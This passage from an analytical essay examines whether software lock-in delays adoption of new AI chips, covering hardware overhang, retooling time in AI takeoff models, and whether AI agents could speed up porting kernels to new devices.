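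It is also hard for compute per dollar to jump ahead by many years of progress at once. A technology that improves by 2% a year needs a 22% gain to jump ahead by ten years, whereas AI chips need a 54-fold gain. The survey's very large jumps in slow-moving trends therefore don't suggest that similar jumps are likely for chips.

AI Impacts also studied AlexNet, the closest case to the one at issue because it used hardware that most computer-vision researchers had ignored for years, and so might have produced a delayed jump. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead in the logarithm of the error rate and six in its reciprocal. The study uses an error rate of 16.4%. Using the winning version's 15.3% would make these leads somewhat larger, but all would still be below ten years.

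This is weak evidence against the idea that lock-in postpones jumps in compute per dollar. The contest had run for only two years, which is too short to establish a trend, and its error rate doesn't measure compute per dollar. GPUs could have made training a network much cheaper while the error rate fell more slowly.

### Hardware overhang

A related idea is the "computing overhang" that Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom describe in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). In this scenario, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers struggle to write software with human-like general intelligence. Once somebody succeeds, there is already enough cheap hardware to run huge numbers of copies. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the reverse, in which the software arrives while the necessary hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI systems remain rare.

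Chess illustrates how much unused potential old computers can have. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish on an ordinary 1994 PC plays as well as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. Better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for that level of play about a hundredfold. Chess programs based on neural networks run less well on such slow hardware.

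In Muehlhauser and Bostrom's overhang scenario, people already own the computers, so new software can spread as fast as they can copy it. But if lock-in has kept customers from buying a photonic chip, there may be only a few prototypes and a design, and someone would still have to manufacture the chips before new software could be widely used on them.

Lock-in can create a true overhang when companies own chips that their software uses badly. AMD's MI355X produced 7.7 times as much text with one model after 25 days of software improvements, and owners could install the new software without buying anything. But once programs reach most of a chip's peak speed, better kernels can't produce another sevenfold rise. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, includes the same objection to overhangs in general, that they happen only once and AI's may already be used up.

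### Retooling time in models of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing some of people's mental work to doing all of it. Researchers who model it have to assume how quickly better chips come into use. In Davidson's model, the best guess is that a chip is released one year after it is designed. The range runs from no delay, for designs that existing factories can make, to 2.5 years, for chips that need a new factory.

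*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for takeoff, the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. On the adoption curve in the table, a device proven at the start of such a takeoff would not receive half of all spending until the third year, so it would help more near the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

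In the shortest takeoffs, new chips matter even less. Davidson explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on developers using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips for training. He also gives about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if AI improved continuously. Smoothing a jump in compute per dollar would therefore not guarantee gradual AI progress overall.

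Davidson's model also leaves out much of the difficulty of moving to a very different device. Coefficient Giving, the funder that published his report, says the model assumes developers improve and scale up current machine-learning methods rather than discover new ones. The model therefore has no separate delay for finding algorithms that suit a neuromorphic or thermodynamic chip.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, developers use the chips to build better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. They estimate that factories can start making a new design within weeks but would need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. They base the 12-month figure on how long Nvidia's AI revenue has taken to double. Developers could get enough chips for the largest training runs sooner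 by reserving a bigger share of production for those runs.

It takes fewer units of a better device to add the same amount of compute. If purchases of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry takes about nine months to double the existing stock with ordinary chips. With chips ten times as powerful, it could double the stock in five or six weeks if every factory could switch to the new design and produce chips at the old rate. That switch would be difficult for a device that uses new materials or manufacturing steps.

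The 12-month estimate also counts all chips made, whether or not programs can use them well. This makes little difference for a new Nvidia GPU but could matter a lot for a new computing paradigm. Davidson and colleagues mention that algorithms adapted to new hardware would have some of the longest delays in software research, but they don't expect these delays to hold back the whole process because they consider such algorithms a small part of software progress.

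By their own estimates, chips could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm and about a million-fold before reaching a basic physical limit on energy efficiency. Most of the possible improvement would therefore require new paradigms, for which developers can reuse the least software. Leaving out the time needed to find suitable algorithms may matter little for the first few chip generations but become a serious omission later.

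Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows why such delays matter in a feedback loop. It defines the "generation time" as the time needed to go around the loop once, and argues that growth can't head toward infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If every new chip required a year of porting, the generation time could not fall below a year, however good each chip was.

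### When AI agents do the porting

AI agents might remove that year of porting. If they keep improving, lock-in could weaken just when AI progress is fastest. Agents that can speed up chip design would probably also be good at writing kernels, so better chips and fast porting could arrive together. The four-year adoption curve in the table might then shorten toward the one year that Blackwell took.

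Agents could also bring several held-back devices into use at once, since cheaper porting helps every rival to the GPU. But the gain available from chips already on sale is modest. If 80% of spending moved to chips with 2.5 times the compute per dollar of Nvidia's, which is Epoch AI's generous estimate for the TPU v6e, average compute per dollar would rise 2.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. A much larger jump would require a much better device, which would most likely be unfamiliar hardware, where agents are still weakest.

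How much time agents save by speeding up porting depends on whether porting can overlap with other work. Suppose a device needs 12 months of porting, 18 months to build up production and six months of testing in data centers. If these stages follow one another, they take 36 months, and agents that cut porting time tenfold reduce the total to about 25. But if programmers can port the software while factories build up production, the device is ready in 24 months with or without agents.

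Some physical work will be hard to shorten. Davidson and colleagues point out that hardware experiments have to be done physically, so an AI system can't test hardware ideas as quickly as it can test code. New chip factories take years to build, and some faults appear only when thousands of chips run together, as Meta found with AMD's GPUs. AI could still reduce these delays by choosing better experiments or finding ways to build factories faster, and Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink as AI improves.

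*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that design teams are already under pressure to check chips in months rather than years, because even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. Faster checking would bring new devices to customers sooner, but a team that misses a fault in the circuits may have to manufacture the chip again, and porting software cannot prevent that.

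Rapid progress could also make laboratories more cautious about switching. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a six-month delay sets a developer back by a factor of two to three, enough to cancel the benefit of a device two to three times as good as a GPU. The leading laboratories might therefore keep training on GPUs while progress is fastest, even if agents could port their software in days.
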